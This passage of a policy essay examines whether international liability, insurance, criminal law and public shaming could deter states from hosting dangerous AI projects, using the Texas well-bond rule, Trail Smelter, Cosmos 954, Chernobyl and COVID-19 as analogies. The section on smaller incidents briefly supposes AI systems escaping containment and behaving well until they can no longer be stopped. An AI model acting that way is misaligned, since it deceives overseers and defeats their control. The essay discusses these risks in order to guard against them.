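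A 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy private insurance against damage that their own assets would not cover. Insurers based the price on a driller's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association. A company could no longer use bankruptcy to escape the whole bill, because it had to buy coverage, usually a bond, to keep operating.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of Texas's bond requirement by comparing firms that already had to hold a bond with similar firms that did not yet have to. This comparison was possible for a year because the requirement took effect for each firm at its first annual licence renewal after March 2002, and the state regulator had assigned renewal months that firms could not change.

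Many of the smallest firms left the industry. Most estimates in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* put the increase in the annual exit rate at about 5 or 6 percentage points, from a base of around 10%. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. Smaller firms that remained cut their output by roughly 5% when the rule began to apply to them. Boomhower found no measurable drop in output at licence renewal in the years before and after.

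Pollution risks also fell. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of state rules fell by about 23%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in Texas may explain part of the improvement. But the fall in abandoned wells came mainly from small firms, as the theory predicts, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

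The rule did not end the problem. Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025) reported that thousands of unused Texas wells were still standing, some leaking brine and methane, and that the legislature had just passed another bill to make companies take more responsibility for them. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 US states the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

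Companies can also pass the liability to someone poorer. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that US wells with low revenue were especially likely to change hands, and to go to firms with lower revenue. The wells produced about as much in later years, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. An AI company might similarly train its most dangerous system in a country that could neither supervise it nor pay for an accident. Injured states would then have a claim against a government that had little to lose.

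### What does not carry over to states

The Texas regulator could stop a driller from operating without a bond. No authority can stop state A from hosting an AI industry, so any similar arrangement would require A's consent.

Much of the improvement in Texas also came from small firms leaving and larger, safer ones taking over. The most advanced AI projects belong to rich companies in powerful countries, and there is no safer company of their size to replace them. Even a rich state cannot pay in full if the harm is large enough, and unlike a small driller, it may be able to resist attempts to collect.

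The risks also differ in kind. Insurers could study the records of thousands of wells and drillers, and an abandoned well costs less than a house, but there are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to set a premium. Still, Texas shows that a firm may change its behaviour when it must put up security in advance, even if the prospect of a later bill had little effect.

States could copy that feature by treaty. Each might place $20 billion in an account outside its control and lose the money if inspectors found that it was not supervising its AI companies. The deposit would remove the need to collect from an unwilling state, but the treaty would cover only states willing to sign it, and they would still have to agree on who would inspect them.

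### Charging for near misses

A different proposal is to impose heavy damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that the injurer pays while it still has money and courts still exist to enforce payment. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for punitive damages of this kind against AI companies in domestic law.

Suppose that A's careless project has a 20% chance of causing a limited accident, such as a system that escapes and is caught within days, and that A would then have a 10% chance of paying its full $1 trillion. A's expected payment for the accident would be $20 billion, twenty times its expected payment for the catastrophe itself. A would therefore have reason to spend a lot on supervision, but it would still go ahead with the project.

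Posner and Sykes oppose damages greater than the harm, because they can make people take wasteful precautions or give up useful activities. But they accept an increase to make up for cases in which the injurer escapes payment. If victims can trace only half of all accidents to an employer, Posner and Sykes would double the damages in the traced cases. A charge for near misses follows similar logic, since it collects in a survivable case what nobody could collect after a catastrophe. But international law doesn't allow punitive damages between states, so A could probably refuse to pay more than the limited accident cost.

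A court would also have to decide how close the accident came to catastrophe, and experts' estimates might differ a thousandfold. The charge would give A and its company a strong reason to hide small accidents, the events other countries most need to learn from. And it would have no effect on a system that caused no small accidents before a very large one.

### Insurance and minimum assets

Compulsory insurance could give an insurer a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. If A had to buy cover for its AI industry, the premium would reflect the insurer's estimate of the danger rather than the minister's. In Shavell's 1986 model, full compulsory cover leads to the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its customer's precautions and adjust the premium accordingly.

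Insurance may make matters worse if the insurer can't see what precautions a firm takes. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. With its own money no longer at risk, the company might save on staff training that the insurer can't check. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this would weaken deterrence. An AI insurer would need access to training records and test results, and A might well refuse to let a foreign company see them.

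Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from false statements by chatbots. But Tran thinks that for the worst AI risks, neither the likelihood nor the size of a loss is known. No insurer could pay a $1,000 trillion claim. Compulsory insurance might still improve supervision by leading insurers to send inspectors into AI laboratories to prevent ordinary accidents. Some of the same precautions would probably also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

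Another option is to let only parties with enough assets take the risk. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this can exclude people who ought to be allowed to go ahead. His example in the 1986 article is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected cost of about $100,000, because accidents are rare. An owner willing to pay $100,000 should be able to run it, even without millions in assets. For AI, requiring assets equal to the worst possible harm would exclude every country, and states that wanted that result could agree on a ban instead.

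### Punishing endangerment

All these repairs take money from a state or a company. Criminal law can instead threaten the people who make the decisions, and it can apply before any harm occurs. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) proposes a new international crime, "postericide", defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Its detailed examples concern climate change, but it also lists AI among the technologies that might cause a catastrophe.

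Postericide is modeled on drunk driving. A driver over the alcohol limit commits a crime even if they get home safely, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the particular journey was dangerous, only that it was of a dangerous type. For postericide, the dangerous type of conduct is creating or worsening what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. A state or a large company would probably carry out such conduct, but international criminal courts try individuals, so prosecutors would have to show which leaders were responsible.

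McKinnon acknowledges that international criminal law has no crime of endangerment. It also generally requires intention, whereas postericide would cover recklessness, which means knowingly imposing an unacceptable danger. Covering recklessness matters for AI because hardly anyone in a laboratory or ministry intends to cause human extinction.

Posner and Sykes offer some economic support for punishing individuals, although they were not writing about extinction. They think international criminal penalties are useful when a leader has no superior, when a state is too weak to pay, or when sanctions on a whole country would do more harm than good. Prison also avoids the judgment-proof problem, at least partly, because a minister who could never pay damages for a catastrophe can still lose years of freedom. Since the crime would not require that any harm occur, the threat of prison would not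 weaken if the minister thought catastrophe unlikely. The threat would still depend on whether any court could have the minister arrested.

The comparison with drunk driving is weakest on where to set the limit. Legislators choose an alcohol limit using data on how often drivers at different blood alcohol levels kill people. No such data exist for training AI systems, so a court would have to base the limit on disputed forecasts, and a defendant could truthfully say that respected experts had thought the project safe. Treaties could set clearer limits, for example by making it a crime to train a system above a certain size without an independent safety test.

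McKinnon raises two practical objections to creating an ambitious new crime. It might further weaken an already fragile court system, and it might lead rich and powerful people to hide what they are doing, which could make extinction more likely than it would be without the law. The second objection is serious for AI because nearly every way of detecting a dangerous project early depends on insiders being willing to talk. Punishing secret work more severely than disclosed work would reduce the problem, but someone who already faced prison for the project itself might still prefer to keep quiet.

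## What states did after past disasters

If fear of a later claim makes governments careful, their behavior around past cross-border disasters should show some sign of it. Lawyers most often discuss a Canadian smelter, a Soviet satellite, the Chernobyl reactor and the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case, one can ask whether anyone claimed a state was responsible, whether the state paid, and whether governments became more careful before the harm or only afterwards.

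### Trail Smelter

A lead and zinc smelter opened in 1896 in Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the United States border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. In the 1920s the company enlarged the plant and built two chimneys 409 feet high. The plant's emissions roughly doubled, from about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. According to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), which contains the awards in the dispute, a farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that the fumes were doing damage, and paid several farmers.

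The United States government took up the matter in 1927. In February 1931, a joint commission of the two countries estimated the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. Canada agreed to pay that amount in a 1935 treaty and paid it that November. The treaty also set up a tribunal, which in 1938 awarded another $78,000 for damage to land between 1932 and October 1937. The tribunal awarded nothing to businesses whose customers had become poorer, because it considered that loss too indirect.

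In 1938 the tribunal did not think it knew enough to set permanent limits on the smelter, so it ordered an experiment lasting until October 1940. Two scientists directed measurements with balloons, aircraft and gas recorders, and could decide how the smelter operated. In the weeks of the first summer when crops and trees were most sensitive, the smelter could emit no more than 100 tons of sulphur a day. It also had to cut back whenever a recorder down the valley showed too much gas for an hour in humid daylight. In 1941 the tribunal found that the smelter had done no damage since October 1937, and it imposed permanent controls.

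The company changed its conduct after the harm but well before the final award, much as France did in the nuclear tests dispute. It built three sulphuric acid plants in 1931, the year the joint commission recommended such equipment, and emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932. The Depression explains part of that fall, and emissions were back up to 6,800 tons by 1935. The company added more equipment in 1936 and 1937. The damage ended some months before the scientists took charge, but those were mostly winter months, so it is hard to say how much the supervision helped.

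The Trail Smelter tribunal could experiment because a mistake would damage only some alfalfa and a few trees. It wanted the smelter to keep running, and it cited a Swiss case in which the court had ruled that a demand to remove all danger from a shooting range near a cantonal border went too far. Its famous principle, that no state may let its territory be used to injure another by fumes, applies only if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. A country worried about an AI system that has not yet harmed anyone could not meet that test.

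### Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union powered some of its ocean radar satellites with small nuclear reactors. One of them, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris, some of it lethally radioactive, across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. In its statement of claim, Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning and had taken months to answer urgent questions about the reactor. The statement is reprinted in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA.

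Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up but claimed only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, a law journal article about the claim, explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and just over a fifth of the cost, without expressly accepting liability.

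Few claimants have had a stronger legal case than Canada, because both it and the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects. The convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. The Soviet Union had accepted this liability years before the launch, but it still relied on a system that failed to move the spent reactor to a higher orbit. It might have been even less careful without the convention, but nobody can tell.

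The Soviet Union changed its practice before it paid Canada anything. *Soviet Space Nuclear Reactor Incidents* (Bennett, 1992) lists no launches of reactor satellites between September 1977 and April 1980. From 1980, the satellites ejected the fuel from the reactor at the end of their working lives, according to the Russian Federation's *Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1997). Soviet officials said this would make the fuel burn up completely if it fell back to Earth. Canada's claim may have helped bring about the redesign. But a few million dollars was a small sum for a superpower's military programme, and the crash had also started a debate at the United Nations about nuclear power in space.

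That debate took much longer than the redesign. The General Assembly adopted principles on the subject on 14 December 1992, almost fifteen years after the crash (Terekhov 1993, *Review and Revision of the Principles*). By then the Soviet Union had stopped launching the satellites. Bennett, who worked for NASA, complained that the Soviet Union had never published the safety studies outsiders needed to check its assurances.

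### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, did far more harm abroad than the satellite. *The Chernobyl Accident*, an early law article on the disaster, records that the European Community banned imports of fresh food from Eastern Europe. About 300,000 people in Germany sought compensation from their own government under German law, but no state brought a claim against the Soviet Union.

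Within weeks of the Chernobyl accident, lawyers were saying that the Soviet Union probably would not have to pay damages. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* reported that the Soviet Union had not joined a treaty that would make it pay for such an accident and had never accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A claimant relying on customary law would have needed to prove carelessness. Several of the affected countries also ran reactors, and some of their governments were probably reluctant to create a precedent that their neighbours could use against them after a future accident.

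Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states had few binding international rules on the safety of nuclear plants, although they had long had them for aircraft and ships. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that governments had treated a plant's safety as a national concern because the plant stays in one country. Chernobyl discredited that argument, and a series of treaties followed. A government could make the same argument today about an AI data centre.

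| Treaty | Main subject | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | warning other states | September 1986 | October 1986 |
| Assistance Convention | help in an emergency | September 1986 | February 1987 |
| Joint Protocol | linking two liability systems | September 1988 | April 1992 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | safety of power plants | June 1994 | October 1996 |
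| Protocol to the Vienna Convention | higher liability | September 1997 | October 2003 |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | extra funds for victims | September 1997 | April 2015 |
| Protocol to the Paris Convention | higher liability | February 2004 | January 2022 |

Within five months of the accident, states agreed to warn and help each other. They took eight years to agree on binding safety duties, and the last of the liability reforms took effect more than 35 years after the accident. Even under these reforms, the company that runs the plant is liable first, public money supplements what the company pays, and the state is not liable for the whole loss.

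The first two treaties came quickly, but they required fairly little of governments, and a duty to report an accident does not make a reactor safer. Norbert Pelzer, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, asks whether all this activity was meant mainly to calm the public, and warns that a treaty open to every state may contain only what the least willing will accept. The 1994 safety convention, for example, leaves out research reactors, partly because they often also have military uses. The Soviet Union did modify its other Chernobyl-type reactors, but only after the explosion and without having faced a claim.

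### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Many politicians accused China of hiding the outbreak in its first weeks, but no state took it to an international court. The International Court of Justice has no general jurisdiction over China. Some lawyers suggested relying on the WHO's constitution, which allows states to bring disputes about its meaning to the Court. It was unclear whether a complaint about the outbreak would qualify. Scientists also disagreed about how the virus had first infected people, and most governments had made mistakes that China could have blamed for their losses.

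The US state of Missouri sued China in federal court over COVID-19 in April 2020. An appeals court held in 2024 that sovereign immunity, which protects foreign states from most lawsuits, barred everything except the allegation that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. China did not appear in court, and in March 2025 a judge ordered it and several Chinese bodies to pay about $24.5 billion.

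The judgment is large but is weak evidence that a state can be made to pay for a catastrophe. It rests on American law and does not hold China liable for causing the pandemic or failing to contain it. Missouri has also had difficulty collecting the money. In late 2025 it was still asking the US State Department to give China formal notice of the judgment, a step towards seizing Chinese property. Wuhan's city government and two Chinese research bodies then sued Missouri in a Chinese court for roughly $50 billion.

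Governments again put more effort into rules for next time. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and handling outbreaks. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, created a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to carry out the rules. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on preventing and preparing for pandemics, but states could not sign it until they had settled an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs. Neither text makes a country pay for letting an outbreak spread. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO.

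### Why states preferred duties of care

The International Law Commission met the same preference when it tried to write general rules. From 1978 to 2006, it worked on who should bear the loss when a lawful activity, carried out with reasonable care, harms another country, a question that the law of state responsibility leaves open. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the project for its last nine years, describes the work in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*.

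Robert Quentin-Baxter, who first led the work, proposed that a state should inform and consult its neighbours about dangerous activities. But under his outline, the neighbours would have had no right of action merely because the state failed to do so. His successor, Julio Barboza, dropped that limit and at first wanted the state to pay for harm even if it had been careful. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful, so the state had done nothing that required it to pay. By the mid-1990s Barboza was proposing that the state should pay only if it had been careless, while the company should pay in any case.

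Members also disagreed about what a government should have to know. In 1984 a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An American company controlled the plant, and developing countries argued that a government in India's position might have neither the knowledge nor the means to judge such a risk. Barboza suggested presuming that a state knew about dangers on its territory unless evidence showed otherwise, and many of these countries objected. A small country that hosts a foreign company's AI data centre could raise the same objection.

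The International Law Commission split its work on prevention from its work on liability in 1992, and in 1997 it decided to finish the work on prevention first. It adopted articles on prevention in 2001 and principles on sharing losses in 2006. Under the 2006 principles, states should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, but the money should come mainly from the company whose activity caused the harm. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) likewise describes a move away from strict liability for states and towards duties to prevent harm.

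According to Pemmaraju, most states wanted the Commission to complete the liability half, and only a few, including Japan and the United Kingdom, preferred to abandon it. From the 1960s onwards, states also accepted strict liability in treaties on nuclear energy, oil pollution and space objects. Those treaties covered particular industries whose accidents people could roughly imagine, and the oil and nuclear treaties placed liability mainly on companies. States have been much less willing to promise payment for whatever harm a new technology might do. They also did not turn the 2001 articles on prevention into a treaty, although courts have since treated much of their content as binding custom.

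### What four cases can prove

Canada and the Soviet Union paid for damage when a treaty had made them liable. No such treaty covered Chernobyl or COVID-19, and no state paid another for either. The cases that led to payment also involved the least harm. Canada paid for fumes that damaged farms and woodland near Trail. The Soviet Union paid for the crash of its satellite Cosmos 954, which was expected to cause less than one cancer death, according to one study cited by Bennett. Iraq's payments for invading Kuwait were an exception, but Iraq had lost a war. A catastrophe caused by an AI company in a powerful country would resemble the unpaid cases in all these respects.

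Four cases are a very small sample, and they are famous because something went wrong. A government that refused to license a factory for fear of a foreign claim would leave no disaster to study. If fear of liability had prevented nine out of ten accidents, a list of accidents would include only the tenth, and the law would look useless. The four cases show that liability does not reliably prevent disasters, since it did not keep Cosmos 954 from falling on Canada, but they cannot show that it never prevents any.

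A better test would compare similar activities with and without the threat of liability, as Boomhower did with Texas oil companies. States rarely allow such a comparison because they choose which treaties to join, and a government that accepts liability may have been more careful to begin with. Old licensing files might be more useful, because they could show whether officials deciding on chemical plants or reactors near a border regularly asked what a neighbour could claim. If they did, that would be evidence of deterrence, which a list of disasters cannot provide.

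The cases also differ from AI because the injured states might later have faced similar claims themselves. The Trail tribunal remarked that an American company might one day injure Canadian interests, so both countries had reason to want fair rules. Governments with reactors had a similar reason to be lenient with the Soviet Union after Chernobyl. Most countries have no company that can build the most advanced AI, so they have less to fear from a strict precedent. They might therefore be more willing to complain, though many rely for trade or defence on the country they would be complaining about.

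### Learning from smaller incidents

Governments survived all four disasters and could improve their rules afterwards. What they learned from Chernobyl in 1986 was valuable because it helped prevent accidents at other reactors. States could learn from a limited AI disaster in the same way, but after human extinction there would be no later accidents to prevent. If an AI escaped and nobody could contain it, understanding the escape might still help stop a second one, but it would come too late for the first.

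For the worst outcomes, then, any learning has to come from smaller incidents. The nuclear industry had one in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted but released little radiation. Governments considered a binding treaty on warning and assistance, but decided it would take too long to negotiate and settled for advisory guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1984 and 1985. Within months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they turned these guidelines into two treaties. The smaller accident had led governments to prepare a draft but not to bind themselves, so neither treaty existed to oblige the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl.

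The Soviet Union had a more direct warning from its own reactors. In 1983, engineers starting up a Chernobyl-type reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, noticed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. The designers told other plants about the defect and said they would correct it, but had not done so by 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers set out this history in 1992.

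States adopted binding rules after an earlier outbreak. SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and China was slow to report it. In 2005 governments rewrote the International Health Regulations to require a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. That rule was in force when COVID-19 appeared, but the virus still spread around the world. People still dispute whether China followed the rule.

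The Soviet satellites are a more encouraging example. When Cosmos 1402 failed to reach a safe orbit at the end of 1982, it ejected its reactor core, which fell over the South Atlantic and, according to Moscow, burned up. In 1988 ground controllers lost contact with Cosmos 1900. *Space Reactor Arms Control* reports that an automatic backup moved its reactor to a higher orbit shortly before it would have fallen, and puts the accident rate for these satellites at about 15 per cent. Engineers had learned from an earlier crash that probably killed nobody, and they could change the design themselves.

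AI companies already report some cases in which their systems did things nobody intended. Such reports are useful if small and large failures have the same causes. The same physics governs minor and major reactor accidents, but a more capable AI system might fail in a way that weaker systems never did, for example by behaving well until it could no longer be stopped. A long run of small, well-handled incidents could then make officials overconfident.

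The 1986 notification treaty would be a poor model for AI in one respect, because it covers only accidents that may affect other countries. An AI system that escaped its test environment and was caught within the hour would not qualify, although other laboratories would badly need to know how it escaped. A treaty on AI could require governments to report contained incidents too, so that hiding one would itself be a breach.

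## Studies of shaming, prosecution and government conduct

Researchers know more about how governments respond to public criticism than about how they respond to liability for disasters. They have followed more than a hundred countries for decades, comparing governments that were criticised with those that were not. None of this research concerns AI, but it can help show whether state A would try to avoid condemnation by supervising its AI company more closely while the system was still in its data centre.

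### How blame could reach a government

Other governments may stop trusting a state that breaks international law. Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, built a theory of international law on this idea in the 2000s. In his account, a state's reputation is what others expect of it, given how it has treated its obligations so far. A breach makes the state look less reliable, so others ask for more in the next negotiation or refuse to deal with it. This loss doesn't require a court order and begins as soon as others notice the breach.

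Guzman concedes that reputation works best when the stakes are modest, and counts arms control and the laws of war among the subjects that international law influences least. A government that saw advanced AI as a military asset would probably treat it like an arms control question.

George Downs and Michael Jones raised another difficulty in 2002, arguing that a state has several reputations rather than one. When a state breaks an agreement, other states ask why, and mainly lose trust in promises it might break for the same reason. A country that pollutes a river because its factories cannot afford filters may still be a dependable military ally. A's trading partners could likewise conclude that A neglects AI safety because it is racing a rival, and keep signing trade deals with it. A would lose only the trust it needs for AI agreements. Losing that trust would hurt a government that wanted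 both it and its rival to accept limits, but not one that wanted no limits.

Foreign criticism can also influence A through its own citizens. Tingley and Tomz explain in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022) that citizens may learn from such criticism what their government has done, become persuaded that it was wrong, or come to expect that it will harm the country. They can then vote, protest or go to court, as campaigners in the Netherlands did over aircraft parts for Israel.

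Officials may also come to follow a rule out of routine. A ministry that has to answer a foreign questionnaire every year must find the records, put someone in charge of them and learn what the questioner considers good practice. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), believe monitoring can change a bureaucracy's habits this way, and perhaps how its officials think, though they did not try to separate the two effects.

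### What voters make of foreign criticism

Tingley and Tomz ran four survey experiments in the United States. In the main one, 2,884 people read about an imagined future in which the country had joined the Paris climate agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25 per cent. Some then read that the government had passed no new laws, and others that it had passed laws to cut emissions by 5 per cent or by the full 25. Half the participants also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

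| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism changed opinion mainly when the government had kept part of its promise. Most people disapproved of doing nothing whether or not other countries criticised it. Without criticism, a government that moved from a 5 per cent cut to the full 25 per cent would gain 9 points of approval. If other countries criticised the smaller cut but not the full one, the gain would be about 30 points. Blame might therefore have most effect on a government that has set up an AI safety office but given it little to do.

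The government could limit the damage with a statement. When it said the critics were right and promised to do more, the drop in approval for the 5 per cent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. Telling foreigners not to meddle helped much less, leaving a drop of 16 points. The experiment ended before anyone could learn whether the government had kept its new promise. A could therefore apologise for weak supervision every year without improving it, at least until voters lost patience.

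These results concern approval of an imaginary policy, and Tingley and Tomz made sure that respondents heard the criticism. Real voters might never learn that foreigners had complained about an AI licensing rule. They would also find the rule harder to judge than respondents found the climate policy, because the climate promise was a number and respondents knew exactly how far the government had fallen short.

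UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts who had registered for UN climate conferences. Of these, 77 per cent supported naming and shaming countries by publicly comparing their efforts, and 57 per cent expected it to have a substantial effect. The respondents know their governments well, but the survey measured their expectations, not what governments did.

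Criticism can also make a government behave worse. Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), uses data from many countries, survey experiments and case studies to argue that shaming often provokes defiance. Citizens may take foreign condemnation as an insult to the nation, and a leader can win support by defying it. Terman gives a small example in Public Seminar. In 2014 the US senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo, and some people in China responded by suggesting "Snowden Street" as the American embassy's address in Beijing.

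Terman argues that the effect of shaming depends on the existing relationship between the two states. A state takes a friend's criticism seriously because it could lose the friendship, but friends are reluctant to criticise. Rivals criticise readily, partly to do damage, and the target has little reason to please them. According to the podcast episode *Why Shaming Other Countries Often Backfires, with Rochelle Terman*, shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to be effective.

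Tingley and Tomz found no clear difference between the effects of criticism from allies and from other countries. In their last experiment, approval fell by 13 to 19 points whether the critics were allies, non-allies or both. But participants read only that the non-allied critics were "not US allies", a description that fits Switzerland as well as China. If China complained about American AI laboratories, many Americans would probably suspect it of trying to slow down a competitor, and Beijing would react in much the same way to an American complaint.

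### Laws passed under pressure

Some of the best evidence that public criticism can change what governments do comes from research on laws against human trafficking. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report grading other countries' efforts against trafficking. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3. Kelley and Simmons followed about 160 countries between 2000 and 2011 to see when each made all forms of trafficking a crime.

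In a given year, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as a country outside it, after adjusting for factors such as civil liberties, women's share of seats in parliament and what neighbouring countries had done. Low grades had the strongest effect. Countries on the watch list were nearly five times as likely to pass one as countries outside the report, and those in Tier 3 were seven to eight times as likely. Countries in Tier 2 were less than twice as likely. A country that dropped to the watch list or below for the first time was about twice as likely to pass a law three years later.

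The threat of losing American aid doesn't seem to explain this. From 2004 a bad grade could in principle cost a country that aid, but the United States rarely imposed the penalty, and the report appeared to influence even countries that received no aid. Some officials clearly cared about the grade itself. When Pakistan moved up from the watch list, its interior ministry said this had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world".

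Kelley and Simmons could not assign the grades at random. The State Department mostly included countries where it had good information and evidence of many victims, and those countries may have had other reasons to act. Kelley and Simmons found no sign that it favoured countries already about to pass a law, and their main results held when they left out the report's first four years or all members of the European Union. They measured laws rather than enforcement, which is a more serious limitation for the question of AI, because a government can make trafficking a crime to get off the watch list and then prosecute hardly anyone.

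### Effects on conduct

Governments find it easier to change a law than to stop torture. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It compared criticism from Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the UN Commission on Human Rights with what each government did afterwards. One scale covered violence such as killings, torture and disappearances, and another covered political rights such as fair elections.

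Governments did not generally become less violent after others shamed them, and their violence often increased after Amnesty criticized them. Torture and disappearances tended to increase after wide condemnation. Political rights often improved, although in the simplest comparison the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither democracies nor countries that had ratified the relevant human rights treaties responded better than other countries.

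Hafner-Burton suggests two explanations, and both could apply to AI. Some leaders can change the law but cannot control the police officers and prison guards who commit the abuses. A's government might similarly pass a licensing law without knowing what engineers do in a laboratory. Other leaders make a visible concession and then undo its effect, for example by holding an election and having their opponents beaten up. A could open its civilian AI companies to inspectors while moving the riskiest work into a military programme.

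The violence may also have risen for reasons unrelated to the criticism. Campaigners speak out when a crisis is getting worse, and their attention may uncover abuses that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for the way critics choose their targets, but warned that the corrected results on violence should be read with particular caution.

In *Shame on You* (2008), Franklin studied 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995. The result was more hopeful, as governments repressed later challenges less after criticism of their human rights record.

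The results may differ partly because of who else applies pressure. In OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, researchers summarising their own work report that criticism by human rights organisations had a strong effect when local groups, other governments or international bodies also applied pressure. *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?*, a research review by Kinzelbach and Lehmann (2015), likewise advises campaigners to coordinate closely with people inside the country, and to work out where its government is vulnerable and how it will respond. For AI, B would probably do better to support A's own scientists and campaigners than to act alone in condemning A.

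Prosecutors can also threaten particular people with punishment. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) examined 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945 and counted the civilians each government deliberately killed between 1989 and 2011. They estimated that governments that had joined the court, which began work in 2002, killed about 47% fewer civilians than similar governments that had not. Governments also killed fewer civilians as the prosecutor opened more cases and as countries wrote the court's crimes into their own law.

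The International Criminal Court's prosecutor had charged only a few dozen people worldwide, so most officials ran little risk of prison. Jo and Simmons argue that the court also deters governments by setting a clear standard, which helps campaigners, voters and aid donors penalise those who violate it. They call this social deterrence. They associated each additional human rights organisation with three to six fewer civilian deaths in countries that had joined the court, and with almost no difference elsewhere. If the same holds for AI, a legal rule and public pressure would achieve more together than either would alone.

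Jo and Simmons also draw on research into ordinary crime, which increasingly suggests that the speed and especially the likelihood of punishment deter people more than its severity. If that holds for governments too, it favours modest, early penalties over an enormous one after a catastrophe.

Governments that already meant to stop killing civilians may have been more willing to join the International Criminal Court (ICC). Jo and Simmons got similar results when they matched countries with similar backgrounds, but matching cannot rule out differences that nobody measured. They saw little effect in Sudan and Libya, where the court had intervened directly. In *Running numbers on ICC deterrence*, published by OpenGlobalRights, they wrote that there was "just enough evidence" to justify international support for the court.

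Jo and Simmons's results are weaker for rebel groups. In a correction, Jo and Simmons (2017) reported that duplicated entries had affected the data on rebels, and that rebels may have killed more civilians in countries that had joined the court. The correction did not affect the results for governments.

We can also infer little about the worst cases from a lower average. Governments in the sample killed an average of 34 civilians a year, excluding Rwanda in 1994. The genocide there raises the average to 230. If pressure halved the number of careless AI projects, the world would be safer, but one of the remaining projects could still cause a catastrophe.

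### Accusations over cyber operations

Hacking by states is the closest parallel in technology, because governments hide what they do and private experts do much of the work. Accusations had become common by 2020. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work in their field, lists several from a few months of that year. For example, Canada, Britain and the United States warned that Russian intelligence services were targeting COVID-19 vaccine research, and American prosecutors charged hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

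Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis concluded in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) that publicly naming states had not obviously produced much shame. Accused states denied the charge or declined to comment, and did not change their behaviour. The accusers did not invoke international law, which made the law look weak or even irrelevant. If state B wants the duty of prevention to matter, it should cite that duty when it complains about state A's AI company.

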